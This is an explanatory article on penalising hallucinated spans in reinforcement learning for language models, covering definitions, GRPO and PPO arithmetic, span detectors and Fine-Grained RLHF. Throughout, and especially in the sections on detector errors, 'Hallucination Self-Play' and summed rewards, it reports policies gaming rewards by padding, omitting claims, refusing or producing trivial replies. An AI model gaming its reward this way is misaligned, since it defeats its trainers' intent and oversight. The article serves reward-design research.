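# Penalties for hallucinated content in reinforcement learning from feedback on language models

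## What an unsupported span is and how a penalty for it enters training

Language models often write fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the material they were given, which researchers call hallucination. One way to reduce it is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and training shifts the model towards answers that score higher. If the reward falls whenever an answer contains unsupported content, training should make the model less likely to produce such content. Research groups have published penalties of this kind since 2023. Their results depend heavily on seemingly minor details, such as how much text each verdict covers and which words receive the penalty.

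### What counts as unsupported

Whether a statement is a hallucination depends on what it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might accept it because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that designers state explicitly how they check claims, by specifying three things: a body of facts, a rule for settling conflicts between sources, and a function that labels each claim true, false or unknown. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is labeled false.

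Some penalties check answers against documents supplied with the question, such as an article to summarise. If the article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, a summary stating that the company exceeded them is unfaithful to its source. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, classifies such errors as faithfulness hallucination. Its other category, factuality hallucination, covers conflicts with world knowledge. For example, naming Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature is an error whatever the prompt contains, because Jon Fosse won. No single text contains all world knowledge, so designers need a substitute to check against, such as pages that a search returns during training or labels stored beforehand.

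Researchers disagree about how to classify claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Liu and colleagues would mark them unknown and not count them as hallucinations by default. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark incorrect and unverifiable facts as one kind of error. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, also group contradicted and unsupported claims together. Grouping them makes sense when the documents should contain everything the answer needs. It is harsher when the evidence comes from a search, because some true statements will count as errors if the search results don't support them.

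Under the broad definition, an unsupported span, or hallucinated span, is a stretch of generated text whose factual content the chosen evidence contradicts or does not support. A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that can be checked on its own. An answer is grounded if the evidence supports every claim in it, and ungrounded otherwise. The verifier, which decides whether the evidence supports a claim, can be a person, a second language model, or a classifier trained on an annotated corpus such as RAGTruth.

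The one-claim standard is strict. Li and colleagues examined how Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answered financial questions. On average, only 2.77 percent of an answer's tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) were hallucinated. But when they sampled eight answers to each question, 94.7 percent of these groups of eight contained at least one ungrounded answer.

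### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes one token at a time, sampling each from a list of probabilities that it recomputes at every step. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and an answer sampled from it is a rollout. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the scorer turns the answers into rewards, and an update to the model's parameters changes the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. The update depends on the advantage, which is how much better or worse than expected an answer or token did. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a positive advantage makes the tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and zero calls for no change. The two algorithms that matter most for hallucination penalties differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

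Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), trains a second network, the value model, alongside the policy. At every token, the value model predicts how much reward is still to come. Each token's advantage is roughly the reward that did come minus this prediction. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. It takes the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability at sampling time and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10 adds nothing further to the update once its probability passes 0.12. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train accurately when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives both problems as reasons to do without one.

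The replacement in *DeepSeekMath* is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, 64 in that work, and GRPO measures each against the rest:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and its usual loss averages over the tokens of each answer, which affects answer length. The advantage is also divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven of eight answers score 1 and the other scores 0, the seven each get an advantage of about +0.38 and the other gets −2.65. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts on which nearly all the answers agree, and notes a variant that omits the division.

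PPO and GRPO usually also penalize the model for drifting from the starting model, whether or not its output is factual. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge. In PPO, the designer subtracts β × log(new probability / starting probability) from the reward at each token, where β sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO puts a similar term directly into the loss. Designers include this penalty because the reward only approximates what they want. Lambert explains that with too much optimization, the training score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. Raising the reward in a way its designers did not want is called reward hacking. With a hallucination penalty, the model could do this by using wording that the verifier tends to pass.

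The drift penalty pulls the policy back towards a model that already hallucinates, so it does not itself make answers truer. Its strength varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient at 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 0.001 for its first model, with the reference replaced by the latest policy every 400 steps. Lambert says many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty.

### Why a reward for correct answers is not enough

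Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding only a correct final answer. Suppose the policy writes four responses to one question. Response A is correct and grounded. Response B reaches the same answer but contains one unsupported span in its intermediate steps. In C and D, the model declines to answer. A correct answer earns 1 and declining earns 0. The table shows each reward, with the GRPO advantage in brackets, when the designer subtracts 0, 0.5 or 1 for the unsupported span.

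| Response | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, grounded | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.51) | 1 (+1.73) |
| B: correct, one unsupported span | 1 (+1.00) | 0.5 (+0.30) | 0 (−0.58) |
| C: declines | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.58) |
| D: declines | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.58) |

With no penalty, B earns the same reward as A, and training makes the unsupported span more likely. A penalty of 0.5 weakens this effect without reversing it. If the penalty exceeds two thirds, B's reward falls below the group mean, and training makes every token in B less likely, including the correct ones. The two-thirds threshold applies only to this group. If all four responses were correct and had one unsupported span each, their rewards would be equal and their advantages zero, however large the penalty. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) makes the general point that when every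 answer in a group succeeds or every answer fails, only the KL term changes the model.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in real training. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared ordinary chat models with counterparts trained for long reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models hallucinated much more across three benchmarks. Li and Ng then read 200 cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. I would not rely heavily on this comparison alone, because several of the reasoning models were only trained to imitate R1's written solutions, without large-scale reinforcement learning, and the paired models may differ in more than their rewards.

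*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. In experiments on small reasoning models, GRPO that rewarded only the final answer made reasoning less faithful in responses with correct answers, though the measurement relied partly on a language model as judge. The likely mechanism, described in *FaithRL* (2026), is that a lucky guess earns the full reward, so training makes the bad steps before it more likely along with the answer. Training also makes sound partial work less likely when it ends in a wrong answer.

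### Five choices in every design

Designing a penalty for unsupported content means choosing the unit of text to judge, the judge, the score for each verdict, the divisor for the total, and the tokens that receive the result. The choices in three published designs are as follows.

| Choice | Wu and colleagues | Li and Ng | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sentence | Sentence of the reasoning | Claim, narrowed to its wrong tokens where possible |
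| Judge | Classifier trained on human annotations | Language model with evidence | Language model with the supplied documents |
| Number | +1 or −1 | +1, 0 or −1 | −1 per wrong token, with a balancing credit for supported tokens |
| Divisor | None | Number of sentences | Number of tokens marked wrong or supported |
| Tokens | Last token of the sentence | All tokens, with the sign reversed in sentences whose verdict conflicts with the answer's advantage | Only the tokens marked wrong or supported |

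The unit scored can be as small as a token or as large as the whole answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives the whole output a single binary score after checking it against retrieved evidence. Smaller units locate errors more precisely, but annotators find it harder to agree on their boundaries. When Wu and colleagues had two annotators label each of 300 examples, the pairs seldom agreed exactly on where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained an error, so Wu and colleagues used the sentence as the unit for factual errors.

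The choice of judge matters because a false statement that the judge accepts receives the same reward as a true one, and a true statement that it rejects receives the same penalty as an invented one. A person can read the evidence closely but cannot score every rollout of a long training run, so the three designs in the table use automatic judges during training.

A scheme that only penalizes gives the model a reason to write less, because an answer without claims cannot contain a false one. A fixed reward for every supported claim encourages padding instead. Li and colleagues raise both objections to earlier token-level rewards. Li and Ng's scheme gives neutral text a reward of zero, so connecting phrases such as "wait" are neither rewarded nor penalized.

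Dividing by the size of the answer makes long and short answers comparable, but it also lets a model reduce its penalty by padding. If two of an answer's eight claims are unsupported, a penalty equal to the unsupported share is −2/8, or −0.25. Adding twelve easy true statements shrinks the penalty to −2/20, or −0.10, without removing either error. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes this dilution as a weakness of the simple rate. Without a divisor, the penalty is −2 in both cases, so padding doesn't reduce it, but leaving out claims still does. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models learned to avoid hallucinations by including less information in their answers, and that the training needed countermeasures.

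Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which tokens to reward or penalize. Basic GRPO applies one advantage to every token in an answer. At the average rate that Li and colleagues measured, a 200-token answer has five or six wrong tokens, and a negative advantage pushes down the probability of the other 194 or so just as hard. They argue that this can make a model terse and overcautious. Part of the damage should cancel over many samples, since the same supported statements also appear in high-scoring answers, but the cancellation is noisy and requires enough of those answers. Marking individual tokens avoids much of that noise, provided the verifier can find the right ones.

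## How unsupported spans are found, and how often the finders err

Researchers train and test most detectors of unsupported spans on one human-labeled corpus, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains 17,790 answers from six language models, which answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described businesses from database records and customer reviews, and summarized news articles. Two annotators independently marked the exact words in each answer that the source material contradicted or did not support, and a third reviewer stepped in when they differed considerably. At least one unsupported span appeared in 43.1 percent of answers overall, 68.6 percent of business descriptions, and about 30 percent of answers in each of the other two tasks.

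Some of the labels follow conventions that a reward designer may not want. Annotators marked true statements if the source did not contain them, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They also marked answers in which the model took a blank database field to mean "no". Niu and colleagues tagged both cases separately so that users could drop them, but any reward built on a detector trained on the default labels will follow the same conventions.

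The two annotators agreed 91.8 percent of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, and 78.8 percent of the time at the span level. So some of the detector error measured on a benchmark reflects uncertainty about where a span begins and ends.

### Measuring a detector with span F1

Researchers compare the characters that a detector flags with the characters that annotators marked:

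precision = characters both flagged and marked / all flagged characters

recall = characters both flagged and marked / all marked characters

span F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

According to one RAGTruth source, 3D ultrasounds work best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model merged the two ranges, and annotators marked the 58-character span "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Suppose one detector flags only the first 23 characters of that span, through the word "weeks". Its precision is 1, its recall 0.40 and its F1 0.57. Suppose a second detector flags all 103 characters from the start of the sentence. Its precision is 0.56, its recall 1 and its F1 0.72.

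The second detector has the higher span F1, but the first flagged the incorrect numbers more precisely. If the flags determined which tokens to penalize, the second detector would also penalize 45 characters of harmless text. Span F1 is a useful summary, but it does not rank detectors by how well they would work as a penalty.

### Two ways to build a detector

A token classifier gives every token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) uses a classifier built on ModernBERT, an encoder, which is a network that reads a whole text at once and does not generate text. The classifier reads the documents, question and answer together, marks tokens with a probability above 0.5 as unsupported, and merges neighboring ones into spans. The larger version has 396 million parameters and checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor, which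 is useful when a training run produces many rollouts.

On RAGTruth, the larger LettuceDetect model reached a span F1 of 58.9 percent, with precision of 64.9 and recall of 54.0. GPT-4-turbo, prompted to do the same task without special training, reached 28.3. On the easier task of detecting whether an answer contains any hallucination, the larger LettuceDetect reached an F1 of 79.2.

Alternatively, a language model can write out the unsupported passages, and a program then searches the answer for each quotation to find its position. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model to do this and to name the type of each error. It scored 57.4 for spans and 81.8 for whole answers on RAGTruth, close to the older classifier's scores.

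A model that identifies errors by quoting them may misquote the text, a failure that token classifiers avoid. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to quote the errors in solutions to mathematics problems. On average, 64 percent of the quotations matched the solution exactly. The others often failed to match because the models had changed the formatting of a formula. Having another model correct the quotations raised the share of exact matches to 98 percent. Min and colleagues used the corrected labels to train TokenHD, a classifier that scores each token directly.

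### Training a detector with span F1 as its reward

A detector that generates text can also reason before it answers. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, found that reasoning did not help the open model Qwen2.5-7B on a single attempt, but helped a great deal when they sampled several attempts and kept the best. This suggested that reinforcement learning could help by making the good attempts more common. Their method, RL4HS, trains the detector with GRPO on 16 attempts per example. The reward is the span F1, except that it is 1 when the detector reports no spans and the annotators marked none.

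Under this rule, the detector earns the full reward on a grounded answer by reporting nothing, but on an ungrounded answer it must match the annotators' spans character for character. The table gives an invented example with four attempts at each kind of answer, showing each reward with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Attempt | Grounded answer | Ungrounded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1: reports nothing | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.76) |
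| 2: reports nothing | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.76) |
| 3: reports a span | 0 (−1.00) | 0.2 (−0.15) |
| 4: reports a span | 0 (−1.00) | 0.8 (+1.68) |

Reporting nothing has an average advantage of +0.12 across both answers, while reporting a span has an average advantage of −0.12. Attempt 3 on the ungrounded answer found part of the error, but training still makes it less likely because attempt 4 scored so much higher. If every attempt at an ungrounded answer misses the span, that answer gives GRPO no training signal.

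Su and colleagues found the same bias in Qwen2.5-7B before training. On all three RAGTruth tasks, attempts that reported no unsupported spans received higher advantages on average. During GRPO training, precision stayed high while recall fell. They had weighted the data so that grounded and ungrounded examples counted equally, so a surplus of grounded examples doesn't explain the drop in recall.

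Lowering the reward for a correct empty report doesn't help under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 therefore give the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0. Su and colleagues scale the advantage instead. Their class-aware policy optimization (CAPO) multiplies every advantage on a grounded answer by 0.5. In the invented case, this changes the average advantage for reporting nothing from +0.12 to −0.13.

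In the real experiment with the 7B model, CAPO raised recall from 47.3 to 51.2, lowered precision from 64.9 to 62.9, and raised span F1 from 54.2 to 55.9. Supervised training on the same data, without reinforcement learning, reached an F1 of 50.1. Su and colleagues also tried dropping the division by the standard deviation, so that a smaller reward for a correct empty report would take effect. Cutting that reward from 1 to 0.1 raised recall from 45.8 to 52.3 but lowered precision from 64.1 to 53.6. None of the three settings they tried matched CAPO's F1.

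### SOPO and the limits of a single number

*SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is a more basic problem than the balance between the two kinds of answer. A single number has to express whether the detector found the right error, covered all of it, and placed the boundaries correctly. When the marked span is only a few words long, a one-token error can drop the F1 from 1.0 to 0.2. The detector then receives nearly the same reward for a near miss as for a wild guess.

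SOPO nevertheless keeps the reward it criticizes, including the full point for a correct empty report, and adds help from a larger teacher model during training but not at test time. When an attempt scores below 0.6, the teacher often explains which reasoning step went wrong and asks a leading question, under instructions not to reveal the answer. The detector can try up to six times. Its reward is the average F1 over its attempts, reduced by a fifth for each extra turn, which discourages it from learning to fail in order to get hints.

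The next table gives percentages pooled over the whole RAGTruth test set. Su and colleagues averaged the scores of the three tasks, so Dong and colleagues recalculated the RL4HS and GPT-5 figures to make them comparable.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted to reason first | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |
| LettuceDetect (2025), 396 million parameters | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
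| LettuceDetect (2026), 2 billion | 60.1 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
| RL4HS with CAPO, 14 billion | 60.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| Dong and colleagues' GRPO baseline, 4 billion | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Dong and colleagues' CAPO baseline, 4 billion | 62.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| SOPO, 4 billion | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |

SOPO scores highest, but the teacher accounts for only part of its margin over RL4HS. Dong and colleagues started all their 4B models from a supervised model that already scored 58.7 before any reinforcement learning. Their own GRPO and CAPO baselines are a fairer comparison, and SOPO beats them by about three points. Its lead was slightly larger when they ran each detector ten times on the test set. They did not repeat the training, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gap.

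CAPO's benefit nearly disappears in this setting. It again raises recall and lowers precision, but F1 rises by only 0.2. Dong and colleagues also argue that CAPO biases the update by scaling advantages after GRPO has centered them on zero. That would be true if the scaling factor varied between attempts at the same example. But as Su and colleagues describe CAPO, the factor depends on whether the checked answer is grounded, which is the same for all 16 attempts, so their advantages still sum to zero.

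GPT-5 finds more of the unsupported text than any trained detector here, but more than two thirds of what it flags is supported. The trained detectors flag less and are right more often, but even SOPO misses 40 percent of the text that annotators marked. GPT-5's precision is probably low partly because the prompt asked for hallucinations without explaining RAGTruth's conventions or how tightly to draw a span.

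### Reliability away from the training corpus

During training, a policy produces text that the detector has never seen, and the style of that text keeps changing. Some of these changes make detectors much less accurate. Kovács and colleagues tested the 2025 version of LettuceDetect on answers containing code, and its span F1 fell to 17 percent. Large language models prompted as judges scored 22 percent or less, largely because they flagged correct new code as invented. The new two-billion-parameter detector, which had code in its training data, reached 60 percent. MiniCheck-7B, which judges whole answers, had 100 percent recall and 50 percent precision on a test set in which half the answers contained errors, the same result as flagging every answer.

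A detector can become much less accurate when the text comes from a different model. TokenHD's largest version scored a token-level F1 of 64.6 on erroneous solutions by GPT-4o-mini, the model whose solutions it had trained on, but only 41.4 on solutions to the same problems by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Min and colleagues then added mathematics solutions by Gemini, along with code, to the training data, and the score on Gemini's solutions rose only to 42.5. Scores fell much less on solutions by other models, so the drop is hard to predict.

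General-purpose models have become better judges, though unevenly. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced HaluCheck, a benchmark in Chinese and English. They inserted errors into factual passages and asked 14 models whether each passage was sound and, if not, where the error was. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 84.9 percent accurate and GPT-5.4 was 71.3 percent accurate, where guessing would score about 50. Locating the errors was harder, with span F1 scores of 73.0 for Gemini and 42.9 for GPT-5.4. Both models now have successors, so these scores may understate how well the models available today perform.

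The HaluCheck figures are not directly comparable with those from RAGTruth, because in HaluCheck the models had to rely mainly on their own knowledge, the errors were planted, and a language model decided whether a reported span matched the planted one. Giving five Qwen3 models web search results improved their detection, and generally helped more than letting them reason.

Qiu and colleagues also tested models on logs of AI agents, in which a model plans, calls tools and reads the results. No model exceeded 72.4 percent accuracy in English or 64.6 percent in Chinese. Fine-tuning two Qwen3 models on HaluCheck data raised their scores on the benchmark but lowered them on outside tests of English text and agent logs, which suggests they had partly learned what planted errors look like.

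### What these errors would do to a policy

The policy receives no penalty for a missed span, and a false alarm makes it less likely to produce a supported statement. If both kinds of error occur at random, training should still move in the right direction. Suppose a detector flags 78 percent of unsupported claims and 10 percent of supported ones, and each flag carries a one-point penalty. The average penalty is then 0.78 for an unsupported claim and 0.10 for a supported one. This difference is smaller than a perfect detector would produce, but it still favors supported claims.

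However, even random false alarms penalize true statements. At these rates, eight supported claims together draw about the same penalty, on average, as one invented claim, so a policy with no reward for content could gain as much by leaving out eight facts as by removing one invented claim.

The share of wrong penalties also grows as training makes ungrounded answers rarer. On a test set in which about 35 percent of answers are ungrounded, the larger 2025 LettuceDetect's precision and recall on whole answers imply that it flags roughly 78 percent of ungrounded answers and 10 percent of grounded ones. Suppose training reduces the ungrounded share to 5 percent and these rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 answers, the detector would correctly flag 39 and wrongly flag 95, so about seven in ten penalties would fall on grounded answers.

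Systematic errors are more dangerous because more sampling does not average them out. The same detector finds 62 percent of the unsupported text in answers to questions but only 35 percent in summaries, so a penalty based on it would penalize invented details in summaries much less often. If a detector regularly passes vague wording or flags exact figures, training will favor vagueness. A detector that comes to report almost nothing, as the GRPO-trained one did, would leave most inventions unpunished. A judge that flags text as readily as GPT-5 would train the policy to say less or to stay close to the source's wording.

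*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows directly that a model can exploit such a detector. The paper trained a generator to write hallucinations that are hard to detect, as practice material for the detector. The generator's reward rose with the share of ten detector runs that failed to flag its text. The generator learned to write faithful answers instead, which the detector correctly passed, and so earned the reward meant for undetected hallucinations.

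Yang and colleagues added checks that the text contradicted the known answer or introduced names absent from the source. The generator then produced refusals and trivial replies that passed the checks, so they penalized those too. With all the safeguards, nine of the ten outputs they read by hand contained a real hallucination, compared with none of ten without the first set of checks. The samples are tiny, but a policy penalized for hallucinating could also resort to refusals and trivial replies.

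That is the only detector in this group with a reported use as a reward for a model that writes answers, and it rewarded hallucination. RL4HS and SOPO use reinforcement learning to train the detector itself, with human labels supplying the reward. Neither their papers nor the two on LettuceDetect report training an answering model against the finished detector. Min and colleagues propose TokenHD as a source of token-level rewards, but have so far used its scores to choose among candidate answers and guide corrections.

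The penalties researchers have trained with mostly rely on other verifiers, such as the sentence classifier of Wu and colleagues. Li and colleagues used a prompted language model, which they checked against human judgments and stress-tested with deliberately noisy labels. Another 2026 design uses the model's internal activations.

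## Fine-Grained RLHF: plus or minus one for each sentence (2023)

In 2023, researchers usually did reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by showing people pairs of answers, asking which was better, and fitting a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each new answer a single score, which PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, applies at the last token. A low score might reflect a false sentence, a digression or an omission, but doesn't show which.

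In June 2023, Wu and colleagues published an alternative called Fine-Grained RLHF. It uses a separate reward model for each kind of error and gives rewards during the answer as well as at its end.

### The annotated answers

To train the reward models, Wu and colleagues built QA-Feedback, which has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The questions come from ASQA, a collection of factual questions with more than one reasonable answer. For example, Canada had two prime ministers in 1920, so a good answer about who held the office that year names both. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages, from which the policy has to write a short explanatory answer.

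Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned T5-large, an open model with under a billion parameters, on human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions. The model then answered the remaining questions, and 15 crowd workers marked the errors in one answer to each question. They looked for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, facts that the passages contradicted or did not support, and missing information. This took about six minutes per question, no longer than the comparisons for standard RLHF.

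Wu and colleagues scored factual errors by sentence because two workers gave the same verdict on 92 percent of sentences. The workers agreed on whether information was missing for 85 percent of answers, and on relevance for 83 percent of sub-sentences, which are the pieces between commas or semicolons.

Workers checked facts only in text that they had not already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. A statement that was both false and off-topic therefore counted only as off-topic. About three quarters of all marked spans fell into these categories, so some factual errors probably went unmarked. When training the factuality classifier, Wu and colleagues also excluded sentences whose only marked error was in one of these categories. This left the classifier without labels for much of the text that a policy would write if it padded its answers.

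### The reward formula

The factuality reward model is a classifier built on Longformer, an encoder for long inputs. It takes the question, the passages and the answer as input, and predicts whether each sentence contains a factual error. A sentence scores +1 if the classifier predicts no error and −1 otherwise. A second classifier scores the relevance of each sub-sentence in the same way, but does not take the passages as input. A third model gives the whole answer a completeness score, which is not limited to +1 and −1.

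With the weights that Wu and colleagues used in their main experiment, the combined formula is:

reward at a token = 0.5 × F + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × C − 0.3 × log(new probability / starting probability)

F is the factuality score if the token ends a sentence, and zero otherwise. R is the relevance score if the token ends a sub-sentence, and C is the completeness score if it ends the answer. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

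Suppose an answer has five relevant sentences without commas or semicolons, and the third sentence is false. If the classifiers judge every sentence correctly, each of the four true sentences earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 at its last token, and the false one earns −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. The total is 3.0 before the completeness reward and the drift penalty, and factuality accounts for 1.5 of it.

The relevance reward can outweigh the penalty for a false statement. If the false sentence contained one comma, it would have two relevant sub-sentences and earn −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1. A true sentence in its place would earn 1.1, so training should still favor true sentences when the policy can produce them. But when it can't, adding the false sentence would earn more than stopping.

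The reward is given at one token, but PPO spreads it to earlier tokens. In these runs, its direct effect on a token's advantage shrank by about 5 percent per token of distance, so a word 20 tokens before the end of the false sentence receives about 36 percent of the penalty directly. Words in later sentences receive none of it, whereas a single score at the end of the answer would affect them too.

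### Why longer answers can earn more

Wu and colleagues sum the sentence scores without dividing by the number of sentences, so each additional sentence that the classifier passes adds 0.5. The next table shows the factuality term alone for variants of the five-sentence answer, assuming the classifier's verdicts are correct.

| Answer | Factuality reward |
|---|---|
| Four true sentences, one false | +1.5 |
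| The false sentence deleted | +2.0 |
| The false sentence corrected | +2.5 |
| The false sentence kept, two true sentences added | +2.5 |

Correcting the error raises the reward more than deleting it does, which is desirable, whereas a rule with only penalties would treat the two the same. But adding two easy true sentences raises the reward as much as the correction does. Repeating a true sentence or splitting one into two would also add 0.5 if the classifier passed the extra sentence. A sentence with three false claims gets the same penalty as a sentence with one.

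The rule also rewards guessing. Adding a sentence that has probability p of being right changes the expected factuality reward by 0.5 × (2p − 1). This is positive whenever p is above one half, so a sentence with a 60 percent chance of being true is worth adding. To make the policy leave out sentences that are less than 90 percent likely to be true, a designer would have to make the penalty for a false sentence nine times the reward for a true one.

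Policies trained for mathematical reasoning have exploited similar sums of rewards. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen models with a reward for each reasoning step. When they summed the rewards, training collapsed almost at once. In their example, preliminary thinking steps scored well, so the model learned to write only those and never solve the problem. They replaced the sum with the lowest score of any step, which extra good steps cannot raise. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) also found that a policy could collect very high returns by repeating unnecessary steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty that subtracts 0.3 from the reward when a solution goes in circles without reaching the right answer.

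These experiments concern mathematics, where a step can be correct but contribute nothing, as can background in a factual answer. Reward models can push towards either longer or shorter answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites studies in which models added many correct but needless steps and others in which they wrote very few. A factuality score that divides by the number of claims has the opposite weakness to a sum. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that a policy can raise such a score by giving less detail.

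### Fewer factual errors, by two measures

On the test questions, the factuality classifier classified 74.9 percent of the starting model's sentences as error-free. Standard RLHF on human preferences raised this to 78.1 percent, and Fine-Grained RLHF raised it to 81.6 percent. A T5 model fine-tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions reached 75.6 percent. These are averages over three runs.

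However, the same classifier supplied the reward, so its scores could rise because the policy had learned what the classifier tends to pass. The human evaluation is better evidence. Wu and colleagues had the same group of workers mark errors in answers to 200 test questions, and the workers found fewer factual errors in the answers from Fine-Grained RLHF than in those from any other model. They also judged its answers more complete than those of standard RLHF in 19.5 percent of cases and less complete in 9.5 percent, with the rest tied.

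The two methods were closer on overall quality. The workers preferred Fine-Grained RLHF's answer in 30.5 percent of cases (61) and standard RLHF's in 24.5 percent (49), a gap that chance could easily produce.

Standard RLHF also greatly reduced factual errors, so a policy can improve without a reward for each sentence. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placing rewards within the answer, because the reward models differed too. Fine-Grained RLHF had three with clearly defined tasks, while the preference model in standard RLHF picked the better of two answers only 57.2 percent of the time, not much better than guessing. A single score from a more accurate preference model might have narrowed the gap.

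Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of reward placement on a different problem, reducing toxic language from GPT-2. Both versions of the training used Perspective, an existing toxicity scorer. One gave a single reward at the end of the text, and the other rewarded each sentence according to how much it changed the score of the text so far. Before training, the average toxicity of the worst of four samples per prompt was 0.192. It fell to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text than the single reward did.

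The toxicity reward avoids the length problem. If the toxicity score goes from 0.10 to 0.30 after one sentence and to 0.25 after the next, the rewards are −0.20 and +0.05. Their sum, −0.15, depends only on the first and last scores, so harmless extra sentences add no reward. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* uses a related subtraction between neighboring steps to stop a mathematics policy from gaining reward by repeating itself. Wu and colleagues did not apply this method to factuality, so their toxicity result supports placing rewards within the text, but not summing +1s over sentences.

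### An imperfect classifier

The factuality classifier was 77.8 percent accurate on the development set, with an F1 of 67.5. About 68 percent of the sentences in its training data were labeled free of error, so a classifier that labeled every sentence error-free would have been right about two thirds of the time on similar data. If the development set had the same mix, the accuracy and F1 imply that the classifier flagged roughly 72 percent of the sentences with errors and 20 percent of those without.

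At those rates, a true sentence earns about 0.30 on average instead of 0.50, and a false one loses about 0.22. Replacing a false sentence with a true one still increases the reward, but guessing becomes more attractive because a sentence now needs only about a 42 percent chance of being true to be worth adding.

Wu and colleagues read 20 of the classifier's mistakes and found that they often involved sentences that paraphrased a passage heavily instead of copying from it. If many of these were false alarms, training would favor copying, which is safe but does not help a policy that must combine several sources. The classifier did better on errors in direct answers to the question, which matter most to a reader. Direct answers contained more than 80 percent of the factual errors that workers marked, and the classifier caught more than 80 percent of those.

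A more accurate classifier does not necessarily train a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models of three sizes on QA-Feedback, using factuality classifiers with accuracies from 64 to 77 percent. The best policies came from moderately accurate classifiers, which gave higher and steadier rewards than the most accurate one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate classifiers led the policies to overfit. But they measured the policies' factuality with another classifier that was only 77.8 percent accurate, and without human checks, so it would be premature to choose a less accurate classifier on purpose.

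### How the three rewards restrain one another

With all three rewards in place, the incentive to write more had little visible effect. Mean length on the development set (apparently counted in tokens) rose only from 96.69 to 101.76. Wu and colleagues then removed one reward at a time. The last column below is an estimate of how much of an average answer the classifier flagged. It is the mean length multiplied by the share of flagged sentences, which assumes that flagged sentences are about as long as the others.

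| Training | Mean length | Sentences judged error-free | Flagged text per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96.69 | 73.5% | 26 |
| All three rewards | 101.76 | 82.5% | 18 |
| Without relevance | 179.31 | 77.1% | 41 |
| Without factuality | 78.08 | 64.0% | 28 |
| Without completeness | 93.92 | 79.9% | 19 |

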